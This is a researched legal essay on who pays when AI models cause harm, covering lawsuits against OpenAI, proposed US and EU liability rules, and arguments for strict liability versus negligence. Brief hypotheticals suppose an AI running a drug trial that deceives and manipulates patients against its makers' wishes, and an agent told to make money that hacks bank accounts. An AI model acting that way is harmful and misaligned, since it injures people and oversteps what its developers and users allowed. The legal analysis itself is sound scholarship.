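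Two 2026 rulings in California let suits against OpenAI advance without deciding whether an AI model is a dangerous product. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a parallel state case concerns the mother's death, and Seeborg doubted that it would resolve everything in the federal one. Both suits include strict liability claims. In San Francisco a state court grouped a dozen cases under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", which is only a label for managing them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a motion in which one side counts five wrongful death claims among eight of the cases, including two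 over the deaths of boys aged 16 and 17.

In Florida, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT is a product and has also raised the First Amendment. A widow suing over the university shooting has told the court that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against the company in October 2026.

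Even where a model counts as a product, a plaintiff may struggle to prove that it was defective. The National Law Review notes that nobody can trace a particular answer to a line of code the way an engineer might trace a crash to a brake. Plaintiffs could instead give the same prompts many times to a model with a certain safeguard and to one without it, and compare the results. But they would need access to both versions, and developers retire old models.

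### Three attempts to write the rule down

A statute could settle whether an AI model is legally a product. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a template bill for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill classifies a frontier model as a product, even when the developer delivers it as an online service, and the developer as its manufacturer. It covers general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. Each state's existing law would determine which kinds of harm can be compensated.

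A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether a person could have understood and stopped it in time, how well the developer had tested it, and whether its refusals were reasonably robust against jailbreaks. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. These rules would help plaintiffs who need to compare an old model with a safer alternative.

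The developer's main defence is that somebody else caused the harm by substantially altering the model. The developer must prove this, and the defence fails if the developer should have foreseen the alteration, so it would seldom help a developer that publishes its model's weights. Following the law or industry practice is not a complete defence, and neither is arguing that the model acted on its own, since the bill denies models legal personhood.

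The Institute's summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), states that only frontier developers are liable. But the bill's text also makes distributors and deployers jointly liable for harm from a defective model when their own conduct was a proximate cause, and it defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, even for private purposes. A victim could collect the whole sum from a small company, which would then have to recover the developer's share. The bill is a template for state legislatures and has no force until one enacts it.

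Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The harms covered would include physical and psychological injury, property damage, and financial and reputational loss. Ordinary products liability is narrower and seldom covers purely financial losses. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue.

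Under the bill, a developer could defend against a design claim by showing that no reasonable alternative design was available, and it would not have to warn of obvious risks. It could not use its terms of service to escape liability. The bill would allow stricter state laws. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

The European Union has gone furthest in treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive took effect in December 2024, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, regardless of how it is delivered, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's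 control are also liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The directive lets individuals claim, without proving carelessness, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of personal data files. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict that defence. It generally cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update it supplied or a security update it failed to supply.

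A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. European courts will also face a version of Conway's problem, because information is not a product according to the preamble. The EU's Court of Justice will probably need to rule on whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information or the behaviour of defective software.

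### Harm without a sale

Products liability law developed around goods that businesses sell, but a model can do damage without being sold. A developer may use a new model for its own research for months before releasing it. If the model breaks into another company's computers during that time, the victim will find it hard to show that the model was a product under the 1998 text, which defines a product as something "distributed commercially". The Future of Life Institute's bill probably covers internal use, because its definition of a deployer includes a person who uses a model for their own purposes. The EU directive may also cover some internal use, since a manufacturer can put a product into service by using it commercially itself.

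Theft is a similar problem. Suppose criminals copy the weights of an unreleased model and use them in an attack. In Europe the developer could argue that it had never put the model on the market or into service. Under the Institute's bill, a court would count poor protection of the weights as evidence of a defect. Elsewhere the victim would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer had guarded the weights carelessly.

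Product liability can still apply to a model that is given away. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract customers is distributing it commercially, as a shop is when it hands out samples. The case for liability is harder to make when a university or volunteer group publishes a model's weights and earns nothing. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for the result. The Institute's bill has no such exemption. Most of these noncommercial publishers could not pay damages for a serious injury, so liability would mainly discourage them from publishing.

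### Strict liability for building the model at all

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers liable for the activity of building and deploying frontier models. This approach avoids the question of whether a model is a product, and it covers harm from a developer's internal use. Users who get bad results can put pressure on a developer by switching suppliers, but the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been a customer. Without liability, he argues, the developer spends too little on safety because it and its users get the benefits while other people bear part of the harm (Weil, 2025, *The case for AI liability*).

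Negligence law should correct this, but Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question. When a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer carried out the usual tests and safety training but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that followed the usual practice would then escape liability for a jailbreak, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

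Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI models reliably safe. In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil replied that even the best current practice might not be good enough, and that the responsible decision would then be to wait. If developers had to pay for the harm no matter how careful they had been, they would have a reason to consider waiting.

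Weil wants courts to extend the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, to the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems. The rule covers activities that are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. Using a chatbot is now common, but only a few companies train frontier models. Courts are usually reluctant to apply the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands. They have less reason to be when a model runs on the developer's own servers, but this remains an obstacle for open-weight models. A court would still need evidence that the risk is high even with reasonable care, and experts disagree about whether it is.

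Ordinary damages cannot deter developers from risking the largest disasters, because the harm would exceed what a developer and its insurers could pay. Weil therefore wants punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that reveal a much larger danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when too few people volunteer, manipulates some into taking part, several of whom suffer terrible side effects. A system that deceives people against its makers' wishes might have done something far worse if it had waited, so the award should reflect that risk as well as the patients' injuries.

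The size of the award depends on how often such warnings occur. Call the harm from a catastrophe H, and suppose there are N near misses for each catastrophe. To make the developer bear the whole expected cost, each near miss must carry punitive damages of H/N. If the most that a developer and its insurers can pay is M, the method works only when

H ≤ N × M

If M is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can account for up to $10 trillion of harm, or a million deaths if a court values each life at $10 million. With only ten near misses, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. Weil accepts that his method would fail if near misses turned out to be rare, and that regulators might then have to approve models before release.

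American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Juries may consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. The awards Weil proposes would often have to be hundreds of times the compensation, and would be based on harm that might have happened to strangers. A state legislature cannot remove these limits. It could pursue the same aim through compulsory insurance or a charge based on risk, but a regulator would then have to estimate the danger in advance, a task Weil hoped to leave to developers.

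Opponents also say strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and keep using the model. This assumes that they receive most of the benefits. Suppose a model does $10 billion of good and is expected to do $3 billion of harm, but its developer earns only $2 billion because much of the good goes to people who never pay for the model, such as patients who receive a drug it helped discover. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the model, even though society would be better off keeping it. Weil supports subsidies for safety research for a similar reason, since the benefits of that research spread well beyond the company that pays for it. His argument is strongest when a few customers want a capability that could hurt many other people.

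## The case for ordinary negligence instead of either label

Weil's proposal and the product bills would add stricter rules to the law that already covers AI developers. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should instead govern frontier models mainly through the duty of reasonable care that everyone already owes. Most scholars who write about AI liability want something stricter, although many of them had self-driving cars or medical devices in mind.

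Ramakrishnan wants courts to ask how careful the developer was, and to answer differently for different uses of the same model. He calls the view that developers owe nothing for misuse indefensible. His position is less lenient than that of Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who has argued that only particular applications should give rise to liability, never the underlying model.

### One duty for many uses

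Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine three cases. Researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. A criminal uses a model with weak safeguards to build a worm that he could not have built without it. Products liability would probably not cover the escaped worm, because the developer had not sold anything. The rule for abnormally dangerous activities probably would not apply to the criminal's worm, because courts seldom apply it to companies that supply dangerous things for others to use. A negligence claim is possible in all three cases, and the question in each is whether the developer took reasonable care against a harm it should have foreseen.

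The maker of self-driving software knows that its product will drive, and can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. The developer of a frontier model has no such list, because one customer uses the model as a tutor, another as a tool for sending email, and another as an agent that buys supplies on its own. The law treats teachers, toolmakers and employers differently, for reasons that depend on what each does. If a court applied the rule for one of these roles to everything the model does, the reasons for that rule would often not hold.

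Products liability can also focus a jury on the product's design when the failure was in the company's conduct. Suppose a developer's filter correctly flags a customer who is planning an attack, but the company has hired too few reviewers and nobody looks at the flag. The model and the filter both worked as designed. In a design-defect case, a California jury would still have to consider the cost and feasibility of a safer design, whereas in a negligence case it would consider how a careful company would have acted, which includes hiring enough reviewers.

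Sharkey answers that plaintiffs in a product case can also use evidence about testing and training data, and that in many states they can bring a negligence claim alongside the product claim. But in 1998 a California appeals court held that a jury that found nothing wrong with a car's design could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A failed product claim may therefore defeat the negligence claim too. This is a good reason to keep the two claims apart but a weaker reason to reject product claims altogether. Ramakrishnan leaves room for them when a model malfunctions badly.

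Two other Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), reach a similar view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* by considering intention. A senator who sues over a false story must show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot does not know things as a journalist does, so a company might escape liability by having a chatbot write the story. Ayres and Balkin would close this gap by holding the people and companies behind the model to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. If a model made up a list of crimes and attributed them to a user's neighbour, a court would ask whether its designers had taken care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its answers. A user who published the list without checking it could also be liable.

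Ayres and Balkin praise the flexibility of negligence, but they would not apply it everywhere. They argue that nobody should owe less care because a machine has replaced a person. A company that uses AI to do a trustee's work would owe the same very high standard of care as a trustee, and strict liability would still apply wherever a human would face it. They also compare a model that defames people to a defectively designed product, though Ramakrishnan is more skeptical of that comparison.

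He also disagrees with them about intention, since he thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the sense the law needs. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The disagreement matters little in an ordinary negligence suit, because the court is judging the developer's care and not the model's state of mind.

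### The coding tutor

Suppose a complete novice learns programming from a model, then uses what he learned to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He could not have done it without the lessons. Under strict liability for all misuse, the developer would have to repay the victim. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this result. Teaching people to program is ordinary and useful, and nothing about this novice suggested that he would steal.

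The larger problem is that the rule could deprive everybody else of lessons. Much of the lessons' value goes to people who never pay the developer, such as the pupils' later employers. As with the model that helped to discover a drug, the developer might owe more for the harm than it earned, even though the lessons did far more good than harm. It would then stop teaching programming, or teach only the basics. Under negligence, the developer would keep teaching. A reasonable company would offer the lessons, so the developer would owe nothing for the thefts.

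The traditional view is that an owner should stop using a machine if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. An English judge said this in 1880, in a case about a traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a farmer's hay. The rule is sensible when the owner receives most of the machine's benefits, but less so when most of them go to others. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which protect many people who never pay for them and which some manufacturers have probably stopped making because of lawsuits.

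Weil would make up the difference with subsidies. But a general grant for AI development would not keep the programming lessons available, because the developer could take the money and still drop them. The government would have to pay for each useful ability separately. An official would then have to estimate the value of programming lessons, medical advice and thousands of other uses, whereas a jury in a negligence case has to judge only the use at issue.

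Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about changes customers make to a model. A university might take a copy of a model's weights, carelessly fine-tune it to diagnose rare diseases, and harm a patient. The university should probably compensate the patient. If the developer were also liable, despite having no reason to distrust the university, it might stop supplying hospitals and researchers. It would also struggle to buy insurance, because neither the developer nor an insurer can foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model.

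These examples defeat strict liability for *all* misuse, but Weil wants a narrower rule. It would cover activities that stay very risky even when people are careful, and programming lessons are not one of them. Ramakrishnan replies that nobody can say where such a rule should start. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but it is unclear whether the rule should cover one that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. The same skill helps defenders repair the flaws. He is right about hacking, but his argument is weaker for the ability to design new pathogens, which he accepts is plausibly abnormally dangerous and which far fewer people need for honest work.

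Negligence liability can make developers too cautious as well, since juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Judges can reduce this effect by ruling early that the defendant owed no duty. Courts have held, for example, that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a driving licence. A judge could protect the coding tutor in the same way and still let a jury hear a case against a developer that ignored clear signs of a planned theft. But judges might use this power too freely and protect careless developers too.

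### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works badly for accidents that would cost more than the developer is worth. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. The safer way carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The riskier way carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage but is more profitable if nothing goes wrong.

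If the developer's assets are $800 billion, under strict liability it has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything whichever release it chooses, an expected loss of $8 billion. Victims would bear the other $4 trillion of possible damage, so the developer has no financial reason to avoid it and chooses the riskier release for the profit.

Under negligence the developer might owe nothing, if a jury thinks it was careful. Suppose it would have a 60 per cent chance of persuading the jury after the safer release and a 10 per cent chance after the riskier one. Its expected loss is then $3.2 billion for the safer release and $7.2 billion for the riskier one. In general, it will choose the safer release when

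extra profit from the riskier release < p × A × (s − r)

where p is the chance of disaster, A is the developer's assets, and s and r are its chances of escaping liability after the safer and the riskier release. Here the right-hand side is $4 billion. Negligence therefore gives the developer a reason to be careful where strict liability gives it none.

Negligence may still give the developer too little reason to choose the safer release. That release saves society an expected $40 billion but saves the developer only $4 billion, so a developer that could earn an extra $10 billion from the riskier release would still choose the riskier one. The example also assumes that both releases have the same chance of disaster. If the safer release halved that chance, strict liability would also favor it, because the developer's expected loss would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion.

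Ramakrishnan gives another example in which precautions do reduce the chance of disaster. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage, and it can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the expected costs based on his figures.

| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
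| Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would spend $10 million, because that costs it least. Under negligence, if juries were sure to accept the $50 million programme as reasonable, the developer would choose it, since paying $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected cost of $60 million. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care would require the $200 million programme, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. If juries insisted on that much, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan believes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive programmes, but on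 his own figures the incentive is enough for the $50 million programme and far too small for the $200 million one.

He also has a point that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its directors that good testing might save the firm after a disaster, which they cannot do under strict liability. But this advice may come too late for a developer that already expects a ruinous judgment. It has little left to lose, and might gamble on releasing a more powerful model quickly to earn enough to survive.

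Weil would address insolvency by awarding punitive damages for near misses, while the developer can still pay. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for the largest risks, partly because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating those risks. He wants the law to require precautions, and independent checks on them, before anyone is hurt. His insolvency argument is therefore a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability as a supplement to regulation, but it does not show that negligence would be enough on its own.

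### Can negligence reach the decision to release?

Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Weil's example of the SUV driver suggests that negligence law mostly ignores how much they do. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" when a model does harm in a way that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent, because the developer did not neglect any reasonable precaution.

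Ramakrishnan replies that the developer may have been negligent in releasing the model at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. A developer that told a jury it knew its model might do something terrible and had no way to stop it would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

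He is right that a court can find the release itself negligent, so Weil's claim is too strong as a statement of law. But Weil better predicts how rarely such a claim would succeed. Few general-purpose models will be too harmful for anyone to use, because the same model that helps one person build a weapon helps millions of others with their work. The woman in the cricket case lost because balls seldom left the ground. Courts have also been reluctant to hold that merely making a product is negligent. A jury would have to weigh all the benefits of a model against a risk that experts cannot measure, which is much harder than deciding whether the developer skipped a standard test.

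Weil is also stronger on what happens after release. A developer that runs ten million copies of an agent will cause roughly ten times as many accidents as one that runs a million, even if it is equally careful with each copy. No jury is likely to ask whether the extra nine million were worth running. Strict liability would make the developer consider this, but the developer would count only the benefits that customers pay for, as with the programming lessons. Strict liability is therefore more attractive relative to negligence when paying customers, rather than other people, get most of the value.

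### What negligence costs victims

Under negligence, people harmed by a model get nothing if the developer acted reasonably in releasing it, even if the developer makes large profits from the release. Other victims must show what the developer did wrong, and few people outside the industry can explain that to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the independent groups that test models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in their old companies, and their groups rely on developers' goodwill for access to new models, so they may not want to testify against developers. Some victims may not even know they have a claim, since a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

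The victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety tests and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to prove that the advice caused the injury, which is one reason Weil prefers that rule.

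Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but a federal appeals court still held the shipowner liable. Victims of AI accidents may get similar help, but they cannot be sure of it when deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit.

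Juries will also have little to compare a developer's conduct with, because the industry is young and its safety practices keep changing. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues use that case in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) to argue that voluntary safety standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, may already carry legal weight in court. But Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks the industry is so young that it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI, according to Weil, who disagrees with him.

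Lawsuits will settle these standards slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and that most cases settle before any court rules on what the developer should have done. States may also adopt different standards. Some developers will argue that they could not have foreseen an accident because it happened in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents, argues that accepting this excuse would put the responsibility in the wrong place, but a court could still accept it.

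Some victims have no negligence claim, however careless the developer was. American courts have long refused, in general, to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, such as those of a lender who relied on an accountant's faulty report. They also limit claims for emotional distress without physical injury. A person who loses her savings to fraud by an AI sales agent could therefore have no negligence claim against the developer.

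The burden of proving carelessness does benefit the public, because it gives plaintiffs a reason to find out how developers make decisions. The complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before a Google announcement. OpenAI says the model passed its tests. Under strict liability, lawyers would have less reason to investigate such a claim, though they might still do so to seek punitive damages. But Ramakrishnan doubts it is fair to make injured people pay for investigations that mainly benefit everyone else. He would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to kill himself, and he accepts that this would bring negligence closer to strict liability.

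## What courts have held about carriers and utilities

Courts have protected carriers and utilities from liability for several different reasons, and have sometimes made them pay damages without proof of negligence. A telephone company rarely has to defend its precautions before a jury when a caller uses the telephone to plan a crime or ruin somebody's reputation. People who compare AI models to infrastructure would like courts to give the same protection to AI developers, who may have to defend their precautions before a jury if a victim sues them for negligence.

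### What makes a business a common carrier

In early common carrier law, judges held a carrier that offered to serve the public responsible for goods almost as an insurer would be, even if it had not been careless. One reason was that customers had no control over the safety of the journey. In the D.C. Circuit's *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), Judge Malcolm Wilkey described this extra duty as something carriers owed in return for being allowed to seek the public's business. Price regulation came later, in the nineteenth century, when railways had near-monopolies.

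The case concerned companies that planned to sell mobile radio services, mostly for dispatching vehicles. The Federal Communications Commission wanted to exempt them from carrier regulation. Wilkey held that a common carrier is a business that in practice serves all potential customers indiscriminately. It may specialise, and it may turn away business that it has no room for or that is not the type it normally accepts. But a company is not a common carrier if it normally decides customer by customer whether to do business and on what terms. The court let the Commission treat the radio companies as private carriers.

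Wilkey also wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in a second 1976 case named *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, about two-way messages on cable television lines. The opinion added a requirement that a communications company's customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". It also established that a company can be a common carrier in one activity and not in another.

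Developers come close to meeting the first requirement when they sell ordinary subscriptions, because almost any adult in a country they serve can open an account on standard terms. Rules about use do not necessarily change this. The cable companies had to prohibit gambling and obscenity on the channels they leased, and the court still considered the service common carriage.

Anthropic's special terms for national security agencies and its decision to reduce Windsurf's access to Claude look more like private carriage. So does offering a developer's strongest model only to selected organisations, because the developer is choosing its customers one at a time. The test applies to each activity separately, so a court could find that a developer serves the public indifferently through its chatbot but acts as a private carrier in these other dealings.

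Refusals are harder to classify. A model's response depends on the wording and context of each request rather than on a short published list, so two people who want the same information may get different results. That is closer to the case-by-case decisions that Wilkey thought incompatible with common carriage. A developer could argue that every customer still gets a model with the same training, just as every customer of a railway faces the same ban on fireworks.

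The second requirement is a bigger obstacle, because the model composes the answer to the user's question. Wilkey was satisfied if the cable customer "explicitly or implicitly" determined the content of the return message, and a developer could argue that a user does this by writing a prompt. But Wilkey had simple signals in mind, some of which conveyed information merely by being sent or not sent. Someone who asks a model how to make a bomb determines the subject of the reply but not the instructions in it, which he asked for because he did not know them.

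Federal statute supports the same conclusion. Since 1996 the Communications Act has defined telecommunications as the transmission of information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". It separately defines information services, which include generating and transforming information and carry no common carrier duties. A chatbot fits the second definition much better. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Ohio classified even broadband internet access as an information service. Congress could still give developers a duty to serve, as Narechania and Sitaraman propose, but a court is unlikely to find that developers already have one.

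### Why carriers escape liability for content

In 1969 Donald Jackson used his weekly radio programme in Buffalo to urge listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording that accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson leased the playback equipment from the telephone company. Anderson took the company a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as a father. A manager listened to the recording and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but the messages continued, with further accusations.

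In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), Anderson sued the telephone company for defamation over statements by one of its customers, Jackson, and lost in the New York Court of Appeals. The court adopted the reasoning of Judge Witmer's dissent in the court below. Witmer thought that Jackson had communicated directly with his callers, and that the company had no more published his words than a firm publishes a libel when it leases someone a typewriter.

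Even if the company had published the messages, Witmer would have given it a conditional privilege to carry them. Without that privilege, Jackson could sue the company if it cut him off, and Anderson could sue if it didn't. To protect itself, the company would have to monitor its customers' messages, investigate whether they were true and become a public censor. It would have to investigate again whenever Jackson changed the recording.

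Judge Domenick Gabrielli, who agreed with the result, thought it made no difference that the company knew about the recording. He pointed out that nobody would hold IBM responsible for a libel written on one of its leased typewriters, even if IBM knew about the libel. The telephone company had less freedom than IBM, because it had to make its equipment available for any legal use. Its regulated terms allowed it to end a customer's service only for certain reasons, and defamation was not one of them.

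The telephone company won, even though its manager had heard the accusations, because it had contributed nothing to the words and had a legal duty to keep supplying the line. The judges contrasted it with a telegraph company, whose employees handled the text of each message. Courts treated telegraph companies as publishers but gave them a conditional privilege. A model contributes far more to its answers than a telegraph clerk did to a telegram.

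Jeremy Howard's comparison of a model to a word processor is much like Gabrielli's typewriter analogy. The comparison holds when users supply the harmful words themselves, for example by asking a model to correct the spelling in a threatening letter, but not when they ask the model to write the threat.

Carriers of goods have relied more on not knowing what they carried. In 1866 a man left a wooden box at a New York wharf for Wells Fargo to carry to California. Nothing about it looked suspicious. It reached San Francisco leaking something that resembled sweet oil, so employees took it to the company's offices to inspect it, as they did with any damaged package. One of them opened it with a mallet and chisel. The box contained nitroglycerine, which exploded and killed everyone present.

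The landlord sued for damage to the parts of the building he had let to other tenants, and lost before the U.S. Supreme Court in *The Nitro-Glycerine Case* (1872). Justice Stephen Field reasoned that if carriers were expected to know what was in every package, they would have to be allowed to inspect packages and refuse them. He thought this would be very inconvenient and would seldom do any good. A carrier could not insist on knowing a package's contents without grounds for suspicion, but if it had good reason to think the package dangerous, it could refuse the package until it learned what was inside.

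The result depended on what people knew at the time. Few members of the public had heard of nitroglycerine in early 1866, and news of another shipment's explosion in Panama eight days earlier had not reached San Francisco. Field wrote that the same conduct could be extreme care in one state of knowledge and gross negligence in another, so a carrier that opened a similar box with a chisel a few years later would probably have lost. Courts are less sympathetic to senders, who know what they have packed. In *Barney v. Burnstenbinder*, where a leaking package exploded, the court blamed the party that had failed to warn the carrier.

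An AI developer cannot claim to know as little as Wells Fargo did, because it tests its models for dangerous abilities and its servers must process every word of a request to answer it. But it may have no reason to suspect a particular user whose questions resemble those of thousands of harmless people. Field's reasoning would then help the developer, because a negligence claim depends on what a careful company would have noticed.

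### What happens when the carrier knows

Congress lets law enforcement stop known use of telephone lines for illegal gambling without asking telephone companies to judge their customers. Under section 1084(d) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), which dates from 1961, a law enforcement agency notifies the company in writing that someone is using a line, or will use it, to send or receive illegal gambling information. The company must then give the customer reasonable notice and cut off the line. Nobody can recover damages from the company for complying, and the customer can ask a court to restore the service.

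This avoids the dilemma that worried Witmer, because the company does not have to listen to calls or decide what is legal, and the customer cannot recover damages from it for complying. A similar law could require a developer to close an account after the police notified it that the customer was using its model for fraud. But the notice would usually come after the model had given some help, and a person planning an attack may need only one good answer. This approach would not work for models with open weights.

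New York demanded more of parcel carriers. Shops on Native American reservations were sending untaxed cigarettes to people elsewhere in the state. In 2000 the legislature banned carriers from knowingly delivering cigarettes to ordinary consumers, and told courts to presume that a carrier delivering cigarettes to a home knew the delivery was unauthorised. United Parcel Service (UPS) settled an investigation under this law in 2005. It promised to train its drivers to look out for cigarettes, keep a database of cigarette sellers, audit shippers it had reason to suspect, and stop serving those that broke the rules. When Congress put new limits on carrying cigarettes in 2010, it exempted UPS on condition that it honoured the settlement nationwide.

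In *New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld findings that UPS had failed to audit 20 suspicious shippers, despite promising to do so, and had knowingly carried untaxed cigarettes. The trial judge had ordered UPS to pay $247 million in taxes and penalties. The appeals court reduced this, partly because the trial judge had counted every package from a shipper that UPS should have audited as a separate breach. UPS had promised to audit shippers, not packages, so the penalty for the audit failures fell from $80.5 million to $20,000. The Supreme Court declined to hear UPS's appeal. In its brief to that court, New York (2020) put the remaining total at nearly $100 million.

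The settlement required UPS to audit a shipper once it had a reasonable basis for suspicion, but not to open every parcel. Field would have let Wells Fargo ask what was in the box at roughly the same point, but the settlement made inquiry a duty rather than a right. The statutes gave UPS further reasons to find out what was in its parcels.

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received many more warnings than UPS did. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file sharing. Over about two years, the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to infringe copyright. Cox warned customers and suspended some accounts. It permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, but cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

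In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, an internet provider. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it. Some lower courts had held providers liable for contributing materially to infringement they knew about. The law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority apparently rejected that standard.

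Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on the narrower ground that Cox did not know who was infringing. Each notice identified a connection, which a family, a coffee shop or even a smaller internet provider might share. She objected that under Thomas's rule, a provider could, without liability, serve a man who told it that his last provider had cut him off for piracy. She also thought the rule made Congress's 1998 safe harbour pointless, because providers would no longer need to disconnect repeat infringers to be protected from liability.

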